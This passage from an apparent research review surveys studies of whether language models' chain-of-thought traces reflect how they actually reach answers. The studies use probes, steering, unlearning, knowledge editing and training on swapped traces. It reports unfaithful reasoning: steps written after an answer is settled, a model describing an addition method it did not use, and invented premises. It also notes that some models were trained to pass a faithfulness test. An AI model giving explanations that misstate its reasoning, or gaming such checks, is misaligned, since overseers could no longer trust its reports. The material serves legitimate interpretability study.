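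Earlier experiments tested small Qwen1.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), none trained for long reasoning, on simple multiple-choice arithmetic questions. They found little sign that the models anticipated their answers. Probes hardly beat chance until the model had calculated the result in its trace, and answers forced 60–80% of the way through the trace were barely more accurate than those forced at the start. No model scored above 50% without a trace, while all but the smallest scored above 75% with one, so these questions were hard for the models and the result fits the pattern above. But the probes read single tokens, a design that also failed on R1. They failed even at the end of traces for common-sense questions, where forced answers did better, which suggests that the weak results are partly due to the probes.

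*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) also found traces that appeared to matter. In nearly all the models tested, the probability of the final answer rose as the model received more of its own trace. However, the average probability could rise even if many individual answers were settled early.

### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A readable answer need not be the one that produces the output. To test this, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, first probed the activations at the last token before the trace and then altered activations while the model wrote. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probe was the average activation before a "yes" answer minus the average before a "no":

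direction = mean(activations before "yes") − mean(activations before "no")

The results for Gemma 2 9B show how the probe's success relates to the usefulness of the trace. The last column gives the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Probe before the trace |
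|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where the trace helped most. The other four models also had their weakest probes on that task.

Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of the direction to the activations at every token the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding an equally large vector in a random direction. In some cases, the model invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. A corrector would find no false statement in the second kind of trace, only the invalid inference.

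The push along the probe's direction also reached the tokens where the model gave its answer, so it may have biased the final choice directly instead of changing an earlier decision. In the one reasoning model tested, the probe had some success in reading the answer from the activations, but pushing along its direction rarely changed the model's answer.

Written reasoning can also change a model's early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced a correct trace with dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted a misleading trace, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms. The models did not need written reasoning for these questions but often followed it anyway. A faulty trace could therefore lead a model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise be right, and correcting the trace would then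 help.

Reading whether a trace is going well is different from reading which answer it will reach. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only three million parameters on a number puzzle. In one example, the model has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. Multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, so the training trace goes back, multiplies 10 by 50 and subtracts 75. After each step, the researchers could check exactly whether the target was still reachable.

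Early in the trace, their probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and by the end they reached about 0.94 on the same scale as above. But adding a "correctness" direction to the activations did not reliably make the model more accurate. Nwadike and colleagues built directions in three ways, including one optimized to make correct answers more likely. In a test of 256 problems, the optimized direction corrected 5 wrong answers and made 3 right answers wrong. A direction taken from the probes and applied across all the attention heads corrected 3 and made 7 wrong.

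This result comes from one tiny model on one puzzle, and a different kind of intervention might work. Solving the puzzle requires a particular next move, which a general push towards correctness may not supply. A written correction does supply that move, so the failure of these directions is not evidence that correcting the text would also fail.

### Text that follows a settled answer

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model's intermediate guesses change for a while, and then one answer becomes stable and highly probable, often within a single step. Later steps don't change its probability. By stopping the reasoning once the answer had stabilized, they shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible loss of performance.

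In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026; a different Li from the one who posed faulty steps as standalone questions) examined individual reasoning steps from nine models on seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens, which converts activations from a layer inside the network directly into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They counted a model as committed once the right answer's probability passed 0.3, and its text as having arrived once the right answer had appeared in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% for one model on a set of planning problems to 91.6% for another on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

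In these percentages, a trace that only lists the options would seem to count as having arrived at the right answer. The method also tracks only the right answer, so it provides little evidence about models that settle early on a wrong one, which is when correction matters most.

In 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatches that Li and colleagues detected, the probability of the answer hardly changed during the step. They call these "confabulated steps" and interpret most of them as text written after the model had settled on an answer. When they tested this by replacing the text of such steps, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step also left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, but part of that difference may arise because confabulated steps come later, so more of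 the trace remains. Replacing a step is closer to correcting it than cutting the trace is, since replacement changes what the step contains. The replacement result suggests that many steps could be wrong, or corrected, without affecting the answer.

A person reading the trace would struggle to identify those steps. Three language models that saw only the text put 82% of the inspected cases in a different category from the one the activations suggested.

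One of their results seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*. Across 35 combinations of model and question set, agreement between activations and text tended to be lower where the trace improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42. The planning problems accounted for much of this, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant. Both results could also be true if essential early steps make the answer readable from the activations long before the trace states it. The later text would then contribute nothing to the answer, even though the trace as a whole was useful.

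A model can also settle early on a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined wrong answers from a model that reasons about images. Before the trace, the right option was slightly ahead on average. After the first quarter of the trace, the wrong option led, and it stayed ahead to the end. Because the study selected wrong answers, some shift towards the wrong option was inevitable, but it didn't have to happen so early. To fix errors like these, a correction would probably have to change the opening of the trace.

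### Adding by one method and describing another

Probes show when an answer becomes readable but not how the model computed it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of the computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated parts of the model with "features", components that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and mapped how the features influenced one another on a given prompt. They then checked the map by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

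For 36 + 59, the researchers found two pathways working in parallel. One estimated the sum as near 92. The other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The map for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of the carrying method.

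An experiment on another prompt provides causal evidence for the last-digit pathway. The model was predicting the publication year in a journal citation, which involved adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes another addition circuit that works in parallel. It computes the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers, which together identify the sum.

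According to Lindsey and colleagues, a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever internal mechanism training produces. This difference is a plausible cause of the mismatch. Suppose the model had written "carried the 2" and a developer corrected it to "carried the 1". Training on the correction would improve the explanation, but the model could learn it without changing either of the pathways that compute the sum. But if the numbers were too long to add in one go, the model might need the written carries as inputs to later steps, so the same correction could change the result.

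The model wrote this explanation after its answer, so the explanation doesn't show that traces written before the answer are usually misleading for sums. The method also gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

### What this predicts for correction

None of these studies trained a model on corrected traces, so they only suggest a prediction about such training. The prediction follows from the two terms of the trace fine-tuning objective, one for writing the trace and one for giving the answer after it.

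If the right answer is already clear before the trace, the answer term adds little to the training loss. At a probability of 98%, it adds −log 0.98, or about 0.02, compared with about 1.39 at 25%. Nearly all of the training signal then comes from the wording of the trace. The model would probably write tidier reasoning but give the same answers as before, with or without a trace.

If the answer forms during the trace, correcting a step can change it. Training on corrected traces should then improve accuracy when the model writes its reasoning. Accuracy on direct answers may improve much less, because they leave out the step the model still needs.

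The outcome is harder to predict if the model starts with a wrong answer. Training might teach it to follow the corrected trace despite its first answer, or might change the first answer too. Since a corrected trace often states the right answer near the end, the model could satisfy the answer term by copying it. Training would then do little to change whatever produced the wrong answer. Running a probe at the last token of the question, before and after training, could help distinguish the two outcomes.

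Being able to read the answer early doesn't reliably show which of these cases applies. The probe may have read a guess that later reasoning happened to confirm. In the Python example, the guess had 90% confidence, and the trace overturned it. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, R1 used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy. Much of the omitted reasoning was unnecessary for the answer, but some of it may have caught mistakes. Correcting a faulty check could therefore matter on the few questions where the guess is wrong.

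A multiple-choice probe may also detect which option looks true rather than which one the model will choose. These are mostly the same option on questions the model usually gets right. Cox and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own probes, which seemed to detect general concepts such as "impossible" instead of a specific answer. Probes that test whether a model represents an implanted fact as true face a related problem.

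Readings taken before the trace are the most useful for finding out what a model has stored, because the trace can't yet have supplied the information. Later readings are less informative, because the model may have needed a few sentences of recall to reach a fact it had already stored.

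## Editing or erasing knowledge in the weights and watching the reasoning

Researchers can also test what an answer depends on by changing the model's weights. They erase from the weights something the model wrote in its trace, or replace a fact it had stored, and then check whether its answers and reasoning change. Trace correction starts with the written reasoning and may change what the model knows. Results from either method are useful for understanding the other, because both depend on how closely the written reasoning and the stored knowledge are connected.

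### Erasing one step at a time

If a researcher deletes a sentence from a reasoning trace, the model may still hold the same information in its weights and use it to answer. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore erase that information from the weights and leave the trace out of the prompt. Their test has four steps.

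1. The model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once directly and once after writing a trace. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree, because otherwise the model may have reached them by different reasoning.
2. They split the trace into sentences and treat each one as a reasoning step.
3. They train the model to make one step less probable, using a method called negative preference optimization (NPO). A penalty keeps the model's predictions on four steps from other questions close to what they were. The training changes only one matrix in each feed-forward layer, a part of the network where earlier research located stored facts.
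4. They ask the altered model for a direct answer, then go back to the original model and repeat the process with the next step.

The training in step 3 targets only nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. When the researchers targeted every word, models often lost the ability to write out reasoning.

A trace passes if erasing any of its steps changes the direct answer:

faithful = 1 if y⁽ⁱ⁾ ≠ y for at least one step i, and 0 otherwise

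Here y is the original direct answer and y⁽ⁱ⁾ is the direct answer after the researchers erase step i. To compare steps within a trace, they measure how much probability the original answer loses:

influence of step i = p(y | original model) − p(y | model without step i)

They tested four models on school science questions (ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA), on whether sports statements are plausible, and on yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA). The table gives the share of questions on which at least one erasure changed the direct answer.

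| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.6% | 44.3% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.4% | 68.6% | 64.9% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0% | 60.0% | 45.3% | 48.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 39.1% | 46.2% | 54.0% | 22.2% |

In 12 of the 16 combinations, erasing steps changed more answers than Lanham and colleagues' method of adding a mistake to the trace. Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a model with several routes to an answer can lose one and still give the same answer.

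They also let the altered models write new traces. GPT-4o-mini judged that the new trace supported a different answer than the old trace did in 67–94% of cases. But the researchers counted only cases where both the direct answer and the answer after a trace had changed, so a new trace in favor of the old answer would have been surprising. The figure shows that the new traces usually fit the new answers, but not how often erasing a step changes the reasoning.

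Human readers were poor at identifying the influential steps. There was a correlation of only 0.15 between a step's measured influence and how strongly people thought it supported the answer. Someone who corrects the step that looks most important may therefore be correcting one that has little to do with the model's direct answer.

### Whether erasing a step does wider damage

An answer might also change because the training damaged the model in general. Tutek and colleagues checked for this and found that, on average, 94.8–99.5% of the answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. The more thoroughly they erased the steps, the more often answers changed (correlation 0.935). They interpret this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful, but stronger training would also do more damage, which could also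 explain the correlation.

Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with two controls in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference. In place of the real step, they erased either an irrelevant sentence of similar length or the step with its words shuffled. If answers change because the model has lost the content of the step, erasing the irrelevant sentence should have little effect.

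| Llama 3 model | Real step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 67.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| 8 billion | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| 70 billion | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

Erasing an irrelevant sentence had a large effect. In one example, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly chose eyeglasses as an object that refracts light. Its answer changed when the researchers erased the step about eyeglasses, and also when they erased a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

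For the 70-billion-parameter model, the shares of answers changed by the real step and by the irrelevant sentence differed by only 1.9 points on average. On StrategyQA, the irrelevant sentence changed 29.7% of answers and the real step changed 25.0%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more alternative routes to an answer, though they did not test this. They also reused the learning rate chosen for the 8-billion-parameter model, which may not suit a model nearly nine times as large.

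These results seem hard to square with the reassuring checks on other questions, especially since the controls also left more than 95% of unrelated answers unchanged in most cases. The two measures count differently, however. The check on other questions averages over single erasures, while a trace passes the main test if any one of its erasures changes the answer. Suppose a trace has eight steps, and each erasure has an independent 3% chance of changing the answer through general damage. The chance of at least one change is then

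1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22

This rate is close to the one that the irrelevant sentence produced in the 8-billion-parameter model. Minor damage from each erasure could therefore explain the whole control result. If so, longer traces should pass more often even in the controls, and they did.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose a mechanism for this kind of damage in knowledge editing, a related technique that changes weights to replace a fact. A layer's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. The researchers compare the change an edit causes along a direction k with the usual variation there:

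relative change = √n × |c| / σ

In this formula, c is the change along direction k, and σ/√n is the typical size of the activations along it, measured over n inputs. In an invented example, a change of 0.1 is negligible where activations usually vary by 10, but ten times the normal variation where they vary by 0.01. A large relative change gives later layers activations unlike any they received in training. The researchers examined this relationship for four editing methods. Larger relative changes went with worse results for ROME and, on most measures, for MEMIT, but not for the newer AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis and did not study unlearning, but the unlearning test also changes feed-forward layers, so it could cause the same problem.

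The controls may also exaggerate the damage. A model assigns low probability to irrelevant or scrambled sentences, and training on improbable text can move the weights further than training on text the model wrote itself. Shuffled words also convey some of the original meaning. Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the control rate may not isolate the effect of the content. The 14-point difference for the 8-billion-parameter model is therefore rough, but it is the best estimate available. The original figures should be adjusted downward in a similar way, and so should Zaman and Srivastava's results from the same test. Other researchers have trained models to score well on this test.

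For the two smaller models, though, erasing the real step changed more answers than erasing other text. The trace was not in the prompt when the models gave those answers, so the erasure must have changed them through the weights. This suggests that writing a reasoning step and answering directly can draw on some of the same stored knowledge.

That is relevant to trace correction because NPO lowers the probability of a written step, which is nearly the reverse of trace fine-tuning. An update aimed only at reasoning text can evidently change direct answers. This doesn't show that training on a corrected step will add knowledge, since it may be much easier to disrupt something an answer depends on than to supply something missing. Given the controls, researchers who find that direct answers change after training on corrected traces should also check whether those answers change as much after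 training on corrected traces for unrelated questions.

### The facts around an edited fact

Knowledge editing can test the effect of replacing a fact instead of erasing it. ROME and MEMIT find weights associated with a fact and change them so that the model gives a new answer. AlphaEdit does the same but limits the change to directions meant to avoid disturbing other knowledge.

Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama-3-8B. The edited model named Ilvermorny when asked directly, so the edit was a complete success by the standard measure. The researchers then asked chains of simple questions, using each answer in the next question. For example, one chain goes from Harry to his house, Gryffindor, and from Gryffindor to Hogwarts. They had mapped 100 chains from Harry to Hogwarts, each with one to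 five questions. After the edit, 80 of them still led to Hogwarts at least some of the time.

Their recovery score measures how well the paths survive:

recovery = Σ [ (R′ / R) / √n ] ÷ Σ [ 1 / √n ]

For each path, R is the product of the probabilities the model gave the original answers before the edit, R′ is the same product afterwards, and n is the number of questions. Suppose a model always named Gryffindor before an edit but does so only 80% of the time afterwards. If its other answer has not changed, the two-question path scores 0.8. A score of 0 means the old fact is no longer recoverable. Dividing by √n gives short paths more weight.

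In the Harry Potter case, recovery was 0.814 for two-question paths, 0.736 for three, 0.484 for four and 0.402 for five. (The published overall score is 0.780, but the formula gives about 0.63 from these values if every path counts.) Longer paths have more links that can fail, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean that the edit had a wider effect.

Baser and colleagues also tested five editing methods on 1,406 question chains, mostly about other subjects. The results below are for Llama-3-8B, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

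| Method | Direct question gives the new fact | Old fact recoverable | Related facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 0.792 | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| RECT | 0.708 | 0.487 | 0.823 |
| PRUNE | 0.875 | 0.187 | 0.696 |
| ROME | 0.833 | 0.134 | 0.685 |

ROME left the old fact least recoverable, but it also did the most damage to related facts. If a model edited to place Harry Potter at Ilvermorny also loses the fact that Gryffindor is a Hogwarts house, its reasoning can no longer get from Gryffindor back to Hogwarts. But the model still hasn't inferred what else would be true if Harry had gone to Ilvermorny. None of the methods removed the old fact while keeping the related facts intact.

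Training on corrected traces could leave similar inconsistencies, where a model gives Canberra as Australia's capital but still places the parliament in Sydney. Fine-tuning on many documents about a new fact may be more likely to change the related facts, because the documents can mention them too.

### Models that reject an edit while reasoning

The researchers had to ask for each link in those chains. A reasoning model writes such chains by itself, and they may include an old fact that conflicts with the edit. Ren and colleagues looked for such conflicts in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. They edited one fact at a time and let the model write a trace before answering.

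Before any edits, the model gave the intended new answer to 3% of the questions. AlphaEdit raised this to 43%. On questions that depended on the new fact without asking for it directly, accuracy rose only from 4.36% to 8.88%. Looking up the new fact and putting it in the prompt instead raised the two scores to 85% and 41.87%. So the model could reason from many of the new facts when they were in the prompt, but rarely when they were edited into its weights.

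The traces show some of what went wrong. In one case, the researchers changed the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, from Oedipus to Dagobert. The trace began with "Dagobert?", but the model then reconsidered and settled on Clovis I, rejecting the edit without recovering the old fact. Dagobert and Clovis were both Frankish kings, which suggests that the edit had still pulled the reasoning towards the wrong subject.

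In another case, the edit changed the constellation of the star Tau Herculis from Hercules to "Hornax". The model wrote that Hornax was the Latin name for Hercules, then that it was the name of the star, and answered Hercules. Here the old fact did survive, and the model invented meanings for the new word that fit it.

Ren and colleagues report that edited models often produce the right next token but then reason back to outdated knowledge. They give a handful of cases and no rate, so it isn't clear how often this happens. In both cases above, the edit determined the opening of the trace but not the conclusion.

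Some edits also severely damaged the model's reasoning. Before editing, the model averaged 53.47% on five sets of mathematics problems. After 100 edits, it scored 0% with ROME and 53.12% with AlphaEdit. A model edited many times with ROME may therefore fail to use a new fact simply because it can no longer reason.

Standard evaluations of editing can miss these problems because they use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it would have predicted each next token. The model never writes a trace, so the test can't detect reasoning that would lead it to a different answer. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares teacher-forced scores with a stricter measure for models that handle images as well as text. It lets the model write freely and counts an edit as successful only if the answer matches the new fact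 and the trace explicitly relies on that fact.

In one of their examples, the image shows the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, and the edit is meant to make the model identify it as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit scored near-perfectly under teacher forcing, but when the model wrote freely, it recognized the library in its trace and rejected the edit. Across the editing methods they tested on Vision-R1, a model trained to reason about images, the stricter score was 5.5 to 99 percentage points lower than the teacher-forced score.

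Some of this gap comes from formatting failures rather than from models rejecting edits. After ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA, which saves compute by training only small added matrices, Vision-R1 never produced a trace in its required format. The effect of contradiction is clearer when results are split by image. With fine-tuning, the success rate was 68.7% when the image was compatible with the edit and 22.4% when it contradicted the edit. With LoRA, the rates were 73.4% and 43.2%.

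Even so, an image is evidence in the prompt, so these failures may have occurred because the model relied on the image, not because old stored knowledge overrode new stored knowledge. The clearest rejections came when Huang and colleagues put the edit in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. Vision-R1's success rate then fell from 57.2% with compatible images to 10.8% with contradictory ones. The rate for LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, fell only from 99.7% to 92.3%. The two models differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that writing out the reasoning gives a model more opportunity to detect a conflict.

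Huang and colleagues then trained a model to resolve such conflicts in favor of the edit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 6,000 traces written by Gemini Flash. In a third of the examples, the trace acknowledges that the image and the supplied fact disagree, and then follows the fact. At test time, a retrieval system finds the relevant fact and puts it in the prompt. (*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) also has the model reason from an edited fact before answering.)

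With contradictory images, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 96.9% of cases, compared with 6.1% for the untrained model, even though the researchers gave the untrained model the right fact directly. Adding RL did not change the fine-tuned model's success rate. The success measure favors traces that cite the supplied fact, as the training examples did, so some of the improvement may only be in wording. But the answers also had to match the supplied facts, which had not appeared in the training data, so the training cannot have worked by storing those facts in the weights. It taught the model to rely on a fact in its prompt over what it saw in the image.

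## Training on wrong, scrambled or irrelevant reasoning

If training on correct traces helps a model because of the traces' content, training on wrong ones should hurt it. Several groups have tested this by training models on wrong or irrelevant reasoning, usually followed by the right answer, and comparing them with models trained on correct reasoning.

Adding a model trained only on questions and answers, with no traces, makes the comparison more informative. If only the content of a trace helps, a model trained on irrelevant traces should do no better than one trained without any. If traces help mainly because the extra tokens allow the network to do more computation, irrelevant traces should work about as well as correct ones.

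A wrong trace need not ruin the answer, and the answer term of the trace fine-tuning objective suggests why. When the trace contains nothing useful, the model can improve on that term only by getting the answer from the question. It may therefore learn to write a trace that doesn't reflect how it computes the answer.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models started from random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge. The correct training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Each entry in a trace either adds a square to the list of squares to explore or marks a square as explored, and gives that square's coordinates and costs. A program can therefore check whether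 a trace is a legal search of the maze.

For the wrong traces, the researchers gave each maze the search trace of a different maze but kept the right path as the answer. Each model learned from 500,000 mazes. One kind of maze had no loops, and the other had randomly placed walls. The table shows how often the models found a legal path. (The comparison includes a no-trace model only for the loop-free mazes.)

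| Trained on | Tested on | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes | Loop-free mazes | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Loop-free mazes | Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Open caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, while the models trained on correct traces wrote valid ones for 97.7% of the loop-free mazes they solved and 81.1% of the random-wall mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, and report largely consistent results.

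Each trace was about a different maze from the one being solved, so its content can't explain the rise from 10.0% to 83.3%, but the extra tokens might. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler dots, but they had not trained their model to answer after dots. These maze models had 500,000 chances to learn to compute a path while writing irrelevant text. Valmeekam and colleagues did not check inside the networks for this.

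They also tried swapping only some of the traces, in a smaller set of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell at first, then rose again as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model trained on a mixture has no reliable rule for when to use its trace, which would explain the dip. Collections of corrected traces that include some bad corrections could have the same problem. But a faulty correction may do less harm than a swapped trace, because it concerns the right problem.

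### Word problems that a program can check

Puduppully and colleagues got a different result with arithmetic. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on iGSM, a collection of artificial word problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of each type in a manatee, and the model must find the number of organs in a salt marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

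A correct trace defines one quantity per sentence and calculates it from earlier ones. The checking program verifies that the arithmetic is correct and that each step uses the right quantities. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the test problems up to 23. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
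| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Swapped traces look good on average, but only because most of the problems up to 15 operations are short. The model trained on them solved every four-operation problem and only 36.6% of those with ten. At no length did it clearly beat the model trained without traces. Correct traces, by contrast, added 74 points at 15 operations and 40 points at 23. (Two runs with identical settings differed by about ten points at 23 operations, so smaller gaps there may be noise.)

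It isn't clear why irrelevant traces help with mazes but not with arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer arithmetic problems need more steps in sequence, and that a network can do only a limited number before it has to write something down. Unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but stay the same size. This explanation fits the results, though neither group tested it directly.

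Shuffling damages the traces less. The researchers scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences and left the rest of each trace intact. The models learned to write a jumble followed by readable steps, so none of their traces passed the check. But with 10% of sentences shuffled, their accuracy was almost the same as that of models trained on correct traces.

This is plausible because the jumbled traces still contain the right names and numbers, their opening steps depend on the fewest earlier ones, and the later steps are still there for the model to use. The check also rejects a trace if any part of it fails. Correcting these traces would make them readable but would probably not make the model more accurate. With 30% shuffled, correction could improve accuracy much more, since accuracy on 15-operation problems fell by 24 points.

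### Correct training and invalid traces

The model trained only on correct traces also wrote invalid ones, more often as the problems got longer. Among its correct answers, 0.5% came with an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Training it for twice as long made little difference. The maze models showed a similar pattern. In one experiment on mazes of varying difficulty, 87.9% of correct paths came with a valid trace when the search was as long as those in training, but only 51.8% did when it was considerably longer.

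These figures don't mean that the models ignored their traces and found the answers some other way. At 23 operations, Puduppully and colleagues had 750 correct answers with invalid traces. In 352 cases the program couldn't parse the trace. In another 377, a step used the wrong quantity, and the researchers worked out how the answer had survived:

- In 234 cases, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or led to the same result.
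- In 119 cases, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20 cases, the wrong value reached the final answer, which happened to match.
- In 4 cases, the model never used the wrong value again.

Coincidences like these are common when there are only 23 possible values. In many of the 377 cases, the answer could have come from the numbers in the trace, even though the trace was formally invalid. In the published counts, validity still predicted accuracy at this length. The model answered correctly in 1,626 of the 1,735 cases with a valid trace (94%) and in 750 of the 2,361 with an invalid one (32%).

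The share of invalid traces may also depend on the quality of training. The paper that introduced iGSM reported a right answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of the 23-operation problems. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe and got 39.7%.

They also tested whether a tidy trace, meaning one with no unnecessary steps, is a sign of planning. Models trained on tidy traces almost always wrote tidy traces. When the training traces instead calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of the model's traces at 15 operations were tidy, compared with 99.9% after training on tidy traces. In another test, the researchers kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity. The model trained on tidy traces then sometimes calculated quantities that only the original question needed, so at least some of its apparent planning was a habit learned from the training traces.

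### Questions about a passage

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used pretrained models and ordinary language. In one question, a passage lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs, and the model has to identify where else he worked while at Haigazian University. A correct trace contains the right relation between the jobs (one took place during the other) and the relevant fact from the passage, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace contains the wrong relation and an irrelevant job from the passage. Both traces end with the right answer.

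The researchers used three question sets: CoTemp QA (questions like this one), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple reasoning puzzles). The table gives the accuracy of the final answers.

| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
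| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on incorrect traces worked best on CoTemp QA for the two small models, training on correct traces worked best on MARCO, and training without traces worked best on bAbI. Correct traces did better than incorrect ones in four of the seven rows.

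The trace scores make the comparison harder to interpret. On CoTemp QA, the Llama-3.2-1B model trained on incorrect traces quoted the right fact in 73.6% of cases, close to the 79.4% for the model trained on correct ones. On MARCO, both small models quoted the right passage more often after training on wrong passages than on right ones (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen). Either the incorrect traces contained more correct material than intended, or the scoring was too generous. In both cases, the two kinds of training differed less than their names suggest.

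Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces were linked to correct answers in the models trained on incorrect traces. They found no statistically significant link and conclude that the two are independent. But failing to find a link doesn't prove that there is none. A link was also less likely to appear in these models than in models trained on correct traces, because they had learned from traces that were wrong whatever the answer.

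In a separate comparison, the researchers trained models on the long traces of DeepSeek-R1. These traces usually gave the highest accuracy, but participants in a 100-person study found them the hardest kind to follow, so a trace can apparently be useful for training without being easy to read.

### Wrong answers from a stronger model

Traces that end in a wrong answer can still contain a lot of good reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B attempt each training problem 64 times. They then fine-tuned smaller, weaker models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on traces that ended in a right answer, traces that ended in a wrong answer (with the wrong answer left in), or human-written solutions.

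These results are for Gemma-2-2B. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks, and in Countdown the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Task | Human-written solutions | Traces with wrong answers | Traces with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |

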